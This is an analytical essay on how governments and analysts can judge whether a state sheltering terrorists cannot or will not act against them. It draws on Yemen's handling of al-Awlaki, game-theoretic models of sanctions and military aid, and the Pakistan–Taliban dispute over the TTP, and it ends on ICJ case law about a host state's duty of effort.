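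A state's acceptance of help should be judged with the same care, because the help may have other uses. Saleh repeatedly asked for 12 armed helicopters during the meeting. "We won't use the helicopters in Sa'ada, I promise," he said, referring to the Houthis' home province. He had good reason to want helicopters whether or not he meant to hunt al-Qaeda, so his requests are almost no evidence of his intentions.

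Not every obstruction was a sign of bad faith. In 2002 Yemeni officials quickly cleared equipment for their own forces while holding up the embassy's, which looks like accepting aid while hindering the country that gave it. But in 2010 Petraeus complained that customs was also holding up equipment for Yemen's own Counter Terrorism Unit, which seems more like bureaucratic obstruction than deliberate policy.

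### The search for Anwar al-Awlaki

Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher born in New Mexico to a Yemeni family, had ties to the men behind the Fort Hood shooting of November 2009 and the Detroit airliner plot. By April 2010 the CIA had authority to capture or kill him. Yemen's public position changed several times that year.

In April al-Qirbi said that al-Awlaki had always been regarded as a preacher, not a terrorist. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yemen balks at possible US strike on cleric Anwar al-Awlaki* reported that Yemen was not hunting him. According to Critical Threats' *Gulf of Aden Security Review*, al-Qirbi also said that the authorities had no contact with him. The review also reported a threat from al-Awlaki's tribe, apparently directed at the United States. In May al-Qirbi told a Kuwaiti newspaper that al-Awlaki was now wanted, but that a Yemeni court would try him because the law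 forbade extraditing citizens (UPI 2010). In June another minister urged al-Awlaki to surrender and asked Washington for proof (Fox News). On 2 November prosecutors charged him in his absence, and the embassy noted that this created a legal basis for his arrest, according to the U.S. State Department's *Yemen charges U.S.-born cleric Anwar al-Awlaki with plotting to kill foreigners* (2015).

The extradition law was a real obstacle to handing him over, but it did not stop Yemen from looking for him or arresting him. In April 2010 the government said it was doing neither. For those months Yemen was not strictly unable to find him, just as Pakistan was not strictly unable to find bin Laden once the ISI had stopped looking.

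Yemen's public statements were also less cooperative than what Saleh said in private. The prime minister called an American attack on al-Awlaki unacceptable, Critical Threats reported. Yet at the January meeting with Petraeus, Saleh had mentioned that al-Awlaki might have survived the December strikes, and had then agreed to the bombers. Someone relying on newspapers would have judged Yemen more obstructive than it was. American officials had the cables and were still not satisfied. In December 2010 Brennan thanked Saleh for his commitment but pressed him for timely information from the people Yemen arrested, according to the White House (2010). Tenet had made much the same request in 2004.

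An American drone killed al-Awlaki in Yemen on 30 September 2011. The United States had wanted him dead for about a year and a half, and it had drones, electronic surveillance and the Yemeni president's invitation. The delay makes it much easier to believe that Yemen, once it had begun to look, was unable to find him.

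## Work out what the host gains by pretending

A government that says it cannot hand someone over may escape punishment, and sometimes it gets paid as well. The more it stands to gain, the more likely an outsider should think it is pretending, before seeing any evidence. Political scientists have tried to work out these gains with game-theoretic models, in which each player does what serves it best given what it expects the others to do. They check the results against records of sanctions, aid and attacks.

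### Passing for a weak host

Many specialists advise governments to sanction states that sponsor terrorists and to help states that only have terrorists on their soil. Bapat and colleagues argued in 2016 that this policy gives sponsors a reason to pose as weak hosts. If the pretense works, the sponsor keeps its trade and can spend some of the proceeds on the group it supports.

The game has three players. A terrorist group wants to force a government, called the coercer, to change its policy. The group operates from a foreign state, which is either a sponsor that wants the group to win or a mere host that wants it to lose. The coercer does not know which. A sponsor decides whether the group attacks, and supplies weapons, money or intelligence at its own expense. If the state is a mere host, the group decides for itself. The coercer sees the attack but not who ordered it, and either imposes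 sanctions on the state or keeps trading with it. The group then wins or loses.

The group's chance of winning depends on two numbers. One is p, its chance if no state helped or hindered it. The other is b, the foreign state's capacity, which runs from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a rich and powerful one. A sponsor multiplies the group's chance by b, and a mere host divides it by b. Sanctions weaken the foreign state, which hurts the group in one case and helps it in the other. In the paper's worked example p is 0.3, which gives these chances when b is 1.4:

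| Foreign state | Group's chance without sanctions | Group's chance with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | bp = 42% | (b − 1)p = 12% |
| Mere host | p/b = 21% | p/(b − 1) = 75% |

Sanctions also deprive both sides of trade. The foreign state loses φ, the value of its economic ties with the coercer. The coercer loses bφ, because the coercer gains more from trade with a more capable state. In the example, φ is 0.18 on a scale where winning the dispute is worth 1.

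### How sure the coercer has to be

Let Ω be the probability, in the coercer's eyes, that it faces a sponsor. Sanctions on a sponsor lower the group's chance by bp − (b − 1)p, which is simply p. Sanctions on a mere host raise it by p/(b − 1) − p/b, which simplifies to p/[b(b − 1)]. The coercer loses bφ in trade either way. So sanctions are worth imposing only if

Ωp − (1 − Ω)p/[b(b − 1)] > bφ.

Multiplying both sides by b(b − 1) and collecting the terms in Ω gives the belief at which the coercer is indifferent:

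Ω* = [p + (b − 1)b²φ] / [p(1 − b + b²)].

When b is 1.4, this threshold is about 94%. Sanctioning a sponsor lowers the group's chance by 0.30 but loses 0.25 in trade, so the coercer gains only 0.05. Sanctioning a mere host raises the group's chance by 0.54 and loses the same amount of trade, so the coercer loses 0.79 in total. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two mistakes, wrongful punishment therefore does about 16 times as much harm as wrongful leniency.

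If the coercer had no trade to lose, the threshold would fall to about 64%. In this example, lost trade accounts for more of the coercer's caution than the risk of hurting an innocent host. A coercer may hold back even when it is nearly certain that the host is lying, so escaping sanctions doesn't show that anyone believed the host.

Some of the numbers should not be read literally. When b is below 1.3, p/(b − 1) is greater than 1, so at b = 1.2 the terrorists in a sanctioned host would have a 150% chance of winning. Capping that chance at 100% lowers the threshold at that value only from about 95% to 92%. A more serious problem is that sanctions are oddly powerful in this game. They leave a sponsored group with a 12% chance of winning, compared with 30% if it had no sponsor, and they raise the chance of a group that is only hosted from 21% to 75%.

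There is some evidence for the second effect, though it suggests a much smaller one. Heffington (2017) argues in *Sanctions* that the instability sanctions cause makes a target state more hospitable to terrorist groups and increases domestic terrorism there. McLean, Hinkkainen and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Economic sanctions and the dynamics of terrorist campaigns* that fear of weakening the target may also make states reluctant to use sanctions. But Heffington's finding concerns attacks inside the target state, whereas the game is about a campaign against the coercer.

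### Why middling states are the hardest to judge

Sponsorship costs the sponsor k, which is 0.35 in the example. A state whose capacity is below k/p, or about 1.17, cannot raise the group's chance enough to justify that cost. The coercer knows this, so it attributes any attack from such a state to the group alone and imposes no sanctions. Bapat and colleagues have in mind states like Joseph Kabila's Congo.

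Above p/φ, or about 1.67, the host is strong enough that a group acting alone would have too little chance of success to attack. An attack therefore suggests that the group has a sponsor. But the coercer does nothing, because it would lose more in trade by imposing sanctions than it would gain from reducing the group's chance of success. Bapat and colleagues think this explains American policy towards Saudi Arabia in the 1990s. Washington suspected the Saudis of supporting al-Qaeda through charities, which the Saudis denied, but sanctions might have raised petrol prices and American interest rates.

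Sanctions occur only when capacity lies between those limits. Even then, in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own behaviour, the coercer punishes only some of the time and unpredictably. Sponsors would carry on if it never punished, but if it always did, they would stop, any remaining attacks would come from independent groups, and the sanctions would fall on states that only hosted them.

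In the game, at a capacity of 1.4, a sponsor that escapes sanctions has a 42% chance of victory, less 0.35 for sponsoring the group, which leaves a net gain of 0.07. A sponsor that is sanctioned ends up 0.41 worse off than if it had left the group alone, so it would give up if the coercer were certain it was a sponsor. If the coercer starts out 95% sure that it faces a sponsor, it responds to about 15% of attacks with sanctions, just enough to wipe out the sponsor's average gain. If it starts out 45% sure, it sanctions after only about 7% of attacks, and the sponsor gains about 0.04 on average. So in the game, a sponsor gains most from pretending when the coercer was already inclined to trust it.

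What the coercer infers from an attack also depends on how much it already suspected the host. A sponsor under suspicion has reason to hold back, so an attack makes it slightly less likely that the host was responsible. Bapat and colleagues use this to explain why India was willing to accept Pakistan's denial after the 2001 attack on the Indian parliament. If the coercer trusted the host, independent groups hold back because they don't expect the coercer to impose sanctions that would weaken the host they are fighting. An attack then looks like a sponsor's work, which is how Bapat and colleagues explain India's decision to reject a similar denial and suspend peace talks after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

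But an attack can raise the coercer's belief from 45% to the 94% threshold only if independent groups hardly ever attack, which in the example means about one time in twenty. Groups in Somalia and Yemen attacked more often than that.

The lower limit of the range is also fragile because it assumes that sponsorship takes extensive resources, and Bapat and colleagues grant that not all of it does. If k were 0.25 instead of 0.35, k/p would be less than 1 and no state would be too weak to sponsor. Shelter and a timely warning take very few resources, and the Taliban even received money and military help from Bin Laden.

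The game also has only two kinds of foreign state, sponsors and mere hosts. A mere host always uses its full capacity against the group, so the game leaves out governments that dislike the group but prefer to spend their troops on other enemies, as Yemen's did, and governments whose own officials disagree. A coercer that has ruled out sponsorship therefore hasn't yet shown that the host is unable to act, because the host may be unwilling and pretending that it can't.

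### What the United States actually did

The game implies that sanctions should be rare, as they were in the record from 1945 to 2005. Few succeeded, but Bapat and colleagues argue that counting successes is the wrong way to judge sanctions. In their game, sanctions work by reducing what a group can draw from its sponsor, whether or not the sponsor abandons the group. That may be right for a long campaign against a group, but it is little help to a coercer that wants one man handed over.

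To test their prediction about middling states, they examined American policy from 1970 to 2005. They used a database of terrorist attacks to identify countries where terrorists had struck American interests, then excluded NATO allies and other major powers, which left 85 countries. They estimated how the odds that the United States would sanction a country in a given year varied with the country's capacity and with the square of its capacity. If the coefficient on capacity is positive and the coefficient on its square is negative, the odds rise with capacity and then fall.

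They found that pattern with four measures of capacity, two based on income per head and two on how far the state reached into its citizens' lives. The effect is modest. With income per head in thousands of 2005 dollars, the published coefficients are 0.18 for income and −0.01 for its square. These coefficients are rounded, so they give only a rough peak of about $9,000, where the odds of sanctions are a little more than twice those for a country with almost no income. Sanctions occurred in less than 5% of the observations, so doubling the odds adds only a few percentage points. The version that uses the logarithm of income puts the peak much higher, at something like $24,000, which few people would call a middling income.

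The test's main weakness is that it counts American sanctions imposed for any reason. Bapat and colleagues argue that a government unsure whether another state sponsors terrorists may punish that state for a different stated reason. Their example is Syria, which was sanctioned over drugs in the mid-1990s although it was seldom thought important in the drug trade. That is plausible for Syria, but in the same data a country's change from democracy to dictatorship multiplied the odds of sanctions by about five, so many of these sanctions probably had nothing to do with terrorists.

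Two other results support the theory less than they appear to. The number of attacks on American interests had no significant effect on sanctions. Bapat and colleagues take this as support, since in their game the coercer responds to capacity rather than to the harm it suffers, but the same result would be expected if Washington imposed the sanctions for unrelated reasons. The volume of trade with the United States also had no significant effect, although in the game the loss of trade is what deters the coercer. The test shows that the United States was somewhat more likely to sanction countries in the middle of the range, but not that doubt about sponsorship was the reason.

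### When strength makes failure look like betrayal

Looking weak can also limit how much trust leaders lose after an attack. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) examines this in peace talks, where moderate leaders on one side promise to keep the peace and extremists among their own people try to wreck the agreement with violence. The other side sees the attack but cannot see how hard the moderates tried to prevent it. Kydd and Walter found that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side believes the moderates are strong. If it thinks they are weak, it did not expect them to stop every attack, so it loses less trust in them.

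An attack is weak evidence of bad faith if an honest leader would probably have failed to stop it too, so a government that isn't trying benefits from a reputation for weakness. Similarly, Pakistan's failure to find bin Laden was weaker evidence of bad faith the harder he was to find.

The main evidence comes from Israel's negotiations with Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. In 1993 and 1994 the Islamist movement Hamas carried out bombings around the signing of each agreement, and the talks went on. In 1994 only 35% of Israelis thought Arafat's organisation could control terrorism, even once it had taken over Gaza and Jericho. In January 1996 he won 88% of the vote in the first Palestinian election. Hamas resumed its bombings in late February, Israeli support for the talks fell sharply, and the Labour government lost the election in May.

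But Arafat's apparent strength was not the only thing that had changed. The attacks of 1996 were Hamas's most sustained offensive up to then, and might have turned Israelis against the talks whatever they thought of him. Hamas may also have been avenging its chief bomb-maker, whom Israel had assassinated. Kydd and Walter answer that, in a study of the conflict from 1991 to 1995, Palestinians did not generally respond to Israeli actions in kind, but that period ends before the bombings they need to explain.

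A later case complicates the theory. Hamas launched ten attacks between July and October 1998, when Israelis had good reason to think Arafat was strong, yet Israel still signed the Wye agreement that October. By then Arafat had done more to prevent attacks. The agreement also required the Palestinians to meet security conditions before Israel gave up territory, and the CIA would check whether they had. Israelis could therefore rely less on guesses about his sincerity.

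Kydd and Walter's result implies that a government has a reason to exaggerate its weakness if it lets an armed group operate. Its enemies at home hear the same message, which limits how far it can exaggerate. If it tells foreigners it cannot control a province, more people there may stop paying taxes.

### Aid that ends when the threat ends

Helping weak hosts, the other half of the usual advice, gives a host another reason to fail. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) models a host that receives US military aid because of a terrorist group. In each round the United States decides how much to give, and the host then negotiates with the group, defends itself or goes on the offensive. The aid improves the host's chances if it fights. But the aid stops if the host destroys the group, so the host does best to contain it instead. Economists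 call this moral hazard, where protection against a problem weakens the incentive to get rid of it.

In Bapat's model, the donor also benefits from the aid, because it gives the host a reason not to make a deal with the group. Such a deal might bring terrorists into government or change policies that suit the United States. Washington may therefore keep paying for a war it does not expect the host to win. An outsider who notices that the money never produces an arrest should ask whether arrests were the donor's main purpose.

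The model holds only if aid follows the threat. Boutton and Carter (2014), in *Fair-Weather Allies*, found that American aid depended heavily on whether terrorists based in a country threatened the United States itself. Boutton explains elsewhere that long insurgencies in Colombia, Peru and the Philippines attracted little American attention until they affected American interests. He also quotes a Yemeni official who said of al-Qaeda's failed attacks on airliners that "the planned attacks were a blessing for us."

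Bapat tested the model on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006 and found that American military aid lengthened a group's survival by 59%. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, repeated the test with more years of data and added British, French and German aid. They counted a group as ended if the army or police defeated it or if it splintered. By their first method, an average amount of aid lengthened a group's life by 30% for Britain, about 34% for the United States and France, and 128% for Germany. A second method, which started from the groups' observed life spans, gave figures between 62% and 110%. Aid from other donors tended to shorten groups' lives, perhaps because it depended less on a particular group surviving.

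Those estimates vary too much to rely on any one of them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since donors may give most to countries with the most stubborn groups. To address this, Kim and colleagues used only the variation in aid that followed the donor's total government spending, arguing that such spending depends mainly on domestic affairs. But a donor's total spending in a given year is the same for every recipient, so the effect of aid could be mixed with that of anything else that changed over the same period, such as the wars after 2001. Their measure of aid also covered peace and security projects in general, including landmine clearance. And only about 69 groups in their data ended between 1990 and 2013, so a few cases could affect the results considerably.

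Even if aid helps terrorist groups last longer, the hosts may not be sparing them on purpose. Dimant, Krieger and Meierrieks (2020) offer another explanation in *Paying Them to Hate US*, which covers 173 countries from 1968 to 2014. According to the Cato Institute's summary, they found that doubling American military aid raised the risk of anti-American terrorism by 4.4 percentage points, about 30% of the average risk. In their account, aid enriches people close to the government and leads to corruption and exclusion, and those who lose out blame the United States. This could happen even if the host were honestly trying to catch every terrorist on its soil.

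Other work suggests that aid can help the donor. Azam and Thelen (2013), in *The Geo-Politics of Foreign Aid and Transnational Terrorism*, found that foreign aid reduces the number of transnational attacks coming from recipient countries. Aid could do this and still keep groups alive, because a government that wanted to please its donor and keep the money coming would let the group survive but stop it from attacking abroad. Ijaz adds that an aided government may move the fighting away from the places it cares about most rather than end it. In both cases the host has more control over the group than it admits, and outsiders might see evidence of this in where the attacks happen.

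Cutting off aid doesn't reliably expose a pretender either. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) found that the disruption of American foreign assistance in 2025 substantially increased conflict, including battles and riots. The study covers foreign assistance in general, so it is weak evidence about military aid to a host with a wanted man on its soil. But if violence rises after a cut, a host that really needed the help would look much the same as one stirring up trouble to get it back.

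### Whom the aid tempts

Aid tempts some hosts more than others. Boutton (2014), in *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation*, found that American aid was associated with less terrorist activity in countries without a rival state and with more in countries that had at least one. A host that fears its neighbour will spend the money on arms against that neighbour, and then needs the terrorist threat to continue so that the aid keeps coming. Boutton found a similar pattern among personalist dictators, who fear coups and need money to pay off possible plotters. Pakistan, with India next door, fits the first description, and Saleh's Yemen fits the second.

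These findings can help an outsider estimate the odds that a host is pretending. If the host faces a hostile neighbour or a likely coup, and the aid would be useful against either, the odds should start higher than for a government whose main worry is the terrorists themselves. Boutton contrasts Yemen with Indonesia, where American help after the Bali bombing of 2002 went to a democratic government that almost eliminated the transnational threat. He is also fairly hopeful about Kenya, whose president loses popularity when terrorism frightens tourists away. But the findings are averages across many countries, so they should shift the odds only moderately, and a host with a rival may still be telling the truth about a particular man.

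In *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), Brekhov disputes that diverted aid is a sign of bad faith. He treats aid as a kind of insurance, in which the donor steadies the recipient's income in return for security cooperation over many years. Under such a bargain, a recipient may receive more aid when it cooperates least. Brekhov argues that some diversion is part of an efficient deal between governments whose interests conflict, and he applies the argument to Pakistan and Yemen after 2001. If he is right, Saleh's use of American-trained troops against the Houthis was partly a diversion that Washington had tacitly accepted in return for his cooperation.

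If both governments understand that some of the aid will be diverted, that doesn't help a host that claims to be unable. It means the host has the means to do more about the wanted man and has negotiated the right not to. The deal is also hard to police, because the donor has to tell the agreed amount of diversion from cheating.

Boutton's remedy for the moral hazard is to pay hosts for their effort instead of for the size of the threat they face, so that they do not lose aid by defeating it. But donors must be able to see that effort, and a host that is only pretending will try to look as though it is working hard. Pascoe (2026), in *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism*, found that countries that ratified United Nations counterterrorism conventions received more aid afterwards, and that aid to them did more to reduce terrorism. Ratification is easy to observe, but it also takes little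 effort, and governments that already meant to act against terrorists may be the most likely to ratify.

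## Ask for steps that can be checked: Pakistan and the Taliban since 2021

On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as head of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in central Kabul. The Taliban had retaken the city the previous August. Their interior ministry first said a rocket had hit an empty house. On 4 August the leadership said it had no information about al-Zawahiri's arrival or stay in Kabul and had ordered an investigation.

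Before 2002 the Taliban had said at various times that they could not find bin Laden, control him or give him up. This time they claimed they had not known al-Zawahiri was there. American officials did not believe them, and told reporters that senior members of the Haqqani network had known about him. They said that after the strike the network's men had moved his wife, daughter and grandchildren elsewhere and kept people away from the house. The network's leader, Sirajuddin Haqqani, is a son of Jalaluddin Haqqani and the Taliban's interior minister, so if the Americans were right, the man in charge of Kabul's police led the people who were hiding al-Zawahiri.

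The statement might still have been true of the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, who lives in seclusion in Kandahar. But Akhundzada could have found out what his own minister's followers knew, and that minister, Haqqani, kept his post.

The Taliban now deny that any current or former al-Qaeda members are in Afghanistan. The team that monitors UN sanctions on the Taliban rejects this in its latest annual report, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025* (2025). The team reports that senior al-Qaeda commanders live in Kabul and that the Taliban keep the group under tight control. A later UN report adds that leaders of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch have received Afghan identity cards, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. A corrupt clerk could have sold them the cards, but the cards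 should still have left records that the Taliban could search if given the names.

In the Doha Agreement of February 2020, the Taliban promised the United States not to host al-Qaeda. The published text gave outsiders no way to check whether the Taliban kept that promise, and the United States learned they had broken it after finding al-Zawahiri on its own. Pakistan has since faced a similar problem with a different group.

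### What Pakistan asks and what Kabul answers

The Pakistani Taliban, or TTP, are separate from the Afghan Taliban but closely allied with them. The group, once led by Baitullah Mehsud, is fighting to overthrow the Pakistani state. UN monitors estimate that it has about 6,000 fighters in five eastern Afghan provinces, and cite estimates of more than 600 attacks in Pakistan in 2025. They think its current leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, spends time in Kabul. Pakistan, which spent a decade explaining why it could not find bin Laden, is now trying to coerce the Afghan Taliban into acting against the TTP.

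Pakistan's demands have ranged from vague to specific. In June 2026 its ambassador told the Security Council that Pakistan had still not seen the "verifiable and non-reversible action" it wanted against armed groups in Afghanistan, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan seeks Taliban action against terrorists* (2026). Pakistani officials have also asked Kabul to move fighters away from the border, arrest them and hand over their leaders. At talks in Istanbul in November 2025 they wanted a written guarantee. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said afterwards that the Afghan delegates agreed in conversation but would not sign.

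Kabul usually answers that no terrorist groups operate in Afghanistan. The News' *UN report raises concern over militants' activity in Afghanistan, impact on Pakistan* (2026) reports that no member state accepted this claim. Kabul also says that Pakistan is blaming others for its own failures. In October 2026 the Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said that Kabul had neither an interest in destabilising Pakistan nor the capability to foment or finance unrest abroad, according to ABC News' *Pakistan urges Afghanistan to act against militants and denies recruiting Afghan fighters* (2026). This statement denies that Kabul sponsors unrest but leaves open whether it could stop the TTP. The plainest claim of inability came during the Istanbul talks of October 2025, when an Afghan source told Reuters that the Afghan side had said it had no control over the TTP.

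These answers contradict each other, because saying the government cannot control the fighters implies that they are in the country. The denial that they are there also conflicts with Chu Hai College's summary, which says that the Taliban relocated 2,000 TTP fighters and family members inland and privately warned the group to limit its attacks. Kabul also denies that Islamic State's Afghan branch exists in the country while announcing raids on its hideouts. The denials seem to be a fixed public position, so outsiders learn little from them about what Taliban officials know.

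### Why the size of the demand matters

Suppose 100 hosts want to curb an armed group but are too weak to destroy it, and another 100 could destroy it but don't want to. If a coercer tells them all to dismantle the group, perhaps 95 of the weak hosts and 99 of the unwilling ones will fail. A host's failure therefore raises the odds that it is unwilling by a factor of only about 1.04 (99/95).

The coercer could instead ask for something smaller, such as cancelling the travel documents the host has given the group's leaders. Perhaps 10 of every 100 weak hosts and 70 of every 100 unwilling ones would fail to do it. Failure would then multiply the odds that the host is unwilling by seven. Success would cut those odds to a third of their previous value, since 90 weak hosts and 30 unwilling ones would comply.

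These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a coercer should look for a step that a weak but willing host can easily take and an unwilling host would not want to take. The order to dismantle the group fails the first condition because it is too hard for a weak host. A public promise fails the second because an unwilling host gives up almost nothing by making one. The coercer must also be able to see whether the host has taken the step, and many otherwise sensible demands fail this condition.

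### Cannot or will not

Pakistan says Kabul will not act. In comments to the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), printed in its *Update on cross-border civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2026), Pakistan accused the Taliban of "patronage and active facilitation". The UN monitors are less categorical. In 2024 they called the Taliban "unable or unwilling" to manage the TTP. In 2025 they reported that the Taliban's historical ties to the TTP made them unlikely to act against it, and that even if they wanted to, they "may lack the ability to do so".

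Pakistani militants sheltered Afghan Taliban during the war against the Americans, and many fought beside them, so much of the Taliban would see turning on these militants now as betrayal. The monitors found that some senior Taliban increasingly see the TTP as a liability, while others still support it.

Analysts often add that Kabul fears driving TTP fighters to Islamic State. The danger is real, since several founders of Islamic State's Afghan branch were former TTP commanders. The monitors report that Islamic State's infiltration of the Taliban's government is thought to be extensive, and that Taliban leaders fear non-Pashtun members will defect. But this fear is a reason to choose not to act, not evidence that Kabul is unable to. It could explain why Kabul leaves the fighters alone or even feeds them, but it explains less well why Kabul would arm them. Amu TV reports the monitors' finding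 that the Taliban had supplied most of the TTP's night-vision devices, thermal imaging and drones, and had also given the group travel documents and weapons licences.

Some evidence also suggests that the Taliban are really weak. Hibatullah ordered a 20% cut in the security forces in April 2025 because money was short, and the monitors say that his orders are not applied uniformly across the country. In Badakhshan, in the north-east, deadly protests against the destruction of poppy fields led the authorities to give farmers 15 days to harvest. But the Taliban reportedly have between 380,000 and 450,000 security personnel, and in 2025 poppy cultivation was still more than 95% below its 2022 peak. Farmers are much easier to coerce than armed comrades, though, so the poppy ban is weak evidence of what the Taliban could do about the TTP.

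Islamic State is a better comparison because the Taliban certainly want to destroy it. They have killed some of its commanders and reduced its attacks inside Afghanistan, but after four years in power they still face about 2,000 of its fighters. The TTP is about three times as large, and its members have friends in the government. Kabul could be telling the truth if it said it could not eliminate the TTP. The claim that it has no control over the group is much harder to believe. The Taliban brokered talks between the TTP and Pakistan in 2021 and 2022 that produced temporary ceasefires, and TTP members have obeyed an order to move inland, so Kabul has some control over them.

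Kabul's strongest reason for inaction does not apply to the help it gives the TTP. A government too weak to seize a man in a mountain valley can still stop issuing him documents. If the monitors are right about the equipment, parts of the Taliban government sponsor the TTP.

The monitors rely heavily on what governments tell them, and some of those governments have a stake in the dispute. Their claim that Noor Wali Mehsud's family received about $43,000 a month came from a single unnamed state. Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, the Pakistani ambassador who made the demand in June, also sent their 2025 report to the Security Council as chair of the sanctions committee. The team writes its reports independently of the chair, and some of its members visited Kabul, so these concerns don't justify dismissing its findings. But claims that several governments share, such as the TTP's presence in Afghanistan,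 deserve more weight than the claim about the payment.

### The fighting since October 2025

On 7 October 2025 the TTP killed 11 Pakistani soldiers in an ambush. Reports of Pakistani air strikes in Afghanistan followed within days, including one in Kabul that may have been aimed at Mehsud. The Taliban said the noise over Kabul was only a sonic boom. Between 10 and 17 October the fighting killed 47 civilians in Afghanistan and injured 456, according to UNAMA (2026). Talks in Doha and then Istanbul produced a ceasefire, and Turkey's foreign ministry announced that both sides had agreed to set up a monitoring and verification mechanism. The next round, meant to settle the details, broke down over the written guarantee.

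Pakistan resumed its air strikes in February 2026. UNAMA counted 499 civilians killed and 1,216 injured in Afghanistan between October 2025 and June 2026. On 28 June a Pakistani jet struck a house in Paktya province, then struck again about twenty minutes later, when villagers had come to dig out the people trapped inside. The two strikes killed 22 civilians. Pakistan said its strikes after a TTP attack in Karachi had killed 25 terrorists, and its army later called the UN's findings baseless, according to Afghanistan International's *Pakistan Army Dismisses UN Report On Afghan Civilian Casualties* (2026). Ahmed's *Pakistan urges Afghan Taliban to stop militants from carrying out cross-border attacks* (2026) reported that by September the UN had counted more than 1,100 civilians killed or injured in Afghanistan since the start of the year. UNAMA has no mandate to count casualties in Pakistan,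 where the authorities say militant attacks killed 3,000 people between January and late October.

China has tried to mediate through talks it calls the Urumqi process. Its special envoy recently visited Islamabad to explore reviving them, but officials were cautious about the prospects (Yousaf, 2026, *No change in Pakistan's Afghan policy*). In early September Pakistan welcomed Chinese mediation but said the Taliban's measures against the TTP had had limited impact (Rahmati, 2026, *Pakistan Welcomes China’s Mediation but Says More Action Needed*). Later that month Pakistani and Taliban forces exchanged fire on the Balochistan border. In November Pakistan and Britain were still expressing concern about armed groups in Afghanistan (Dawn, 2026, *Pakistan, UK express concern at threat posed by terrorist groups*).

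When Pakistan said Kabul's measures had limited impact, it conceded that Kabul had taken some, and it judged them by the number of attacks. September 2026 had the most militant attacks in Pakistan of any month in 12 years, according to Geo News' *Pakistan slams Afghan Taliban's 'diversionary claims', demands verifiable counterterror action* (2026). But that total also depends on things Kabul does not decide, such as how well Pakistan's forces perform and what the separatist Balochistan Liberation Army does. Even if Kabul had sincerely moved 2,000 people inland, attacks could still have risen. To judge whether a host is trying, a coercer has to examine what the host did as well as what happened afterwards.

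### Which demands gave evidence

| Demand | Kabul's response | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that no one will use Afghan soil against other countries | Given repeatedly | Almost none |
| A written guarantee | Refused in Istanbul | Almost none |
| "Verifiable and non-reversible action" | Unmet, according to Pakistan | Very little, because nobody has said what would count |
| Relocation away from the border | About 2,000 fighters and relatives moved | Good evidence that Kabul can find and move them |
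| Handover of leaders | Pakistan is still asking | Little, because refusal is likely either way |
| An end to support | Support continued, according to the UN monitors | The best evidence of unwillingness, if the reports are right |

Pajhwok Afghan News' *China stresses counterterrorism; IEA rules out use of Afghan soil* (2026) reported that Kabul gave China the same promise about Afghan soil in August 2026. Kabul's widely reported refusal to sign in Istanbul was little evidence of whether it sponsored the TTP. A government that sponsored the group would not want to sign, and neither would an honest one that could not stop every attack, since each attack would put it in breach. A signature would also have given little assurance, because the Taliban had signed the Doha Agreement and al-Zawahiri was living in Kabul two years later.

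Relocation was a better demand because it required Kabul to find the fighters, reach them and make them move. But the fighters could return, and Pakistan has worried about that from the start. Asif has said that this was a concern when Kabul asked for 10 billion rupees to move them west. Pakistan could have offered to pay in instalments for each family still at the new site when an outside observer checked every few months. This would have tested Kabul's effort at a modest cost, although the men might have left their families there and gone back to the border.

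Asking for irreversible action makes matters worse, because a host can easily undo most of the steps it takes. It can release prisoners, as Yemen did with Jamal al-Badawi, and reopen camps. A handover is harder to reverse, but it is the step the Taliban are least likely to take against former comrades. Pakistan would do better to ask for regular inspections than for permanent action.

Outsiders could do some of that inspecting. UNAMA established the place, time and number of victims of shelling in remote border villages, so an organisation with similar access could probably tell whether a named camp was empty. It would need the Taliban's permission and precise addresses. The UN monitors have already published approximate ones. For example, they place Mukarram Shah, the leader of a TTP faction, in the Lal Pura district of Nangarhar. Travel documents are easier to check, because any foreign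 border post can see whether Kabul has cancelled one.

By September 2026 Sirajuddin Haqqani had reportedly offered Pakistan talks and a joint mechanism to settle their disputes. Pakistan replied that it wanted concrete and verifiable action first. Its caution is understandable, since earlier talks had brought only temporary ceasefires and a joint committee can be used to stall. But without some mechanism, there is no verifier both sides accept. Pakistan could have replied with the name and address of one wanted person and a date for an inspection, which would have tested the offer without resuming political talks.

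## Apply the legal tests of unwilling and unable

In 2024 the UN monitors called the Taliban "unable or unwilling" to manage the TTP, without saying which. Judges and governments face the same question in three areas of international law, and the consequences for a host that honestly fails are different in each.

| Area of law | Who judges | What they examine | If the host honestly cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
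| Responsibility for harm to other states | The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states | What the host knew, what means it had and what it did | It has broken no duty |
| Trial of a wanted person | The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals | Whether the host's justice system can obtain the suspect and the evidence | The ICC may keep the case |
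| Self-defence | At first, the state that suffered the attack | Whether the host can and will stop the attackers | The victim may use force on the host's territory, if the doctrine is good law |

### A duty of effort: Iran, Albania and Zaire

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The embassy repeatedly asked the Iranian authorities for help, and none came. In May 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible. It found that the authorities knew they had a duty to protect the embassy, knew that it needed help urgently, had the means to help and did nothing.

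The judges contrasted Iran's failure to free the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 with its response that February, when an armed group seized the embassy and Iranian officials quickly returned it to the diplomats. Iran could hardly claim that it lacked the means nine months later. Some ministers may nevertheless have been powerless by November. The prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned two days after the attack, while Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, endorsed the occupation. The Court judged Iran as a single state despite these divisions, so the weakness of the officials who might have complied was no defence.

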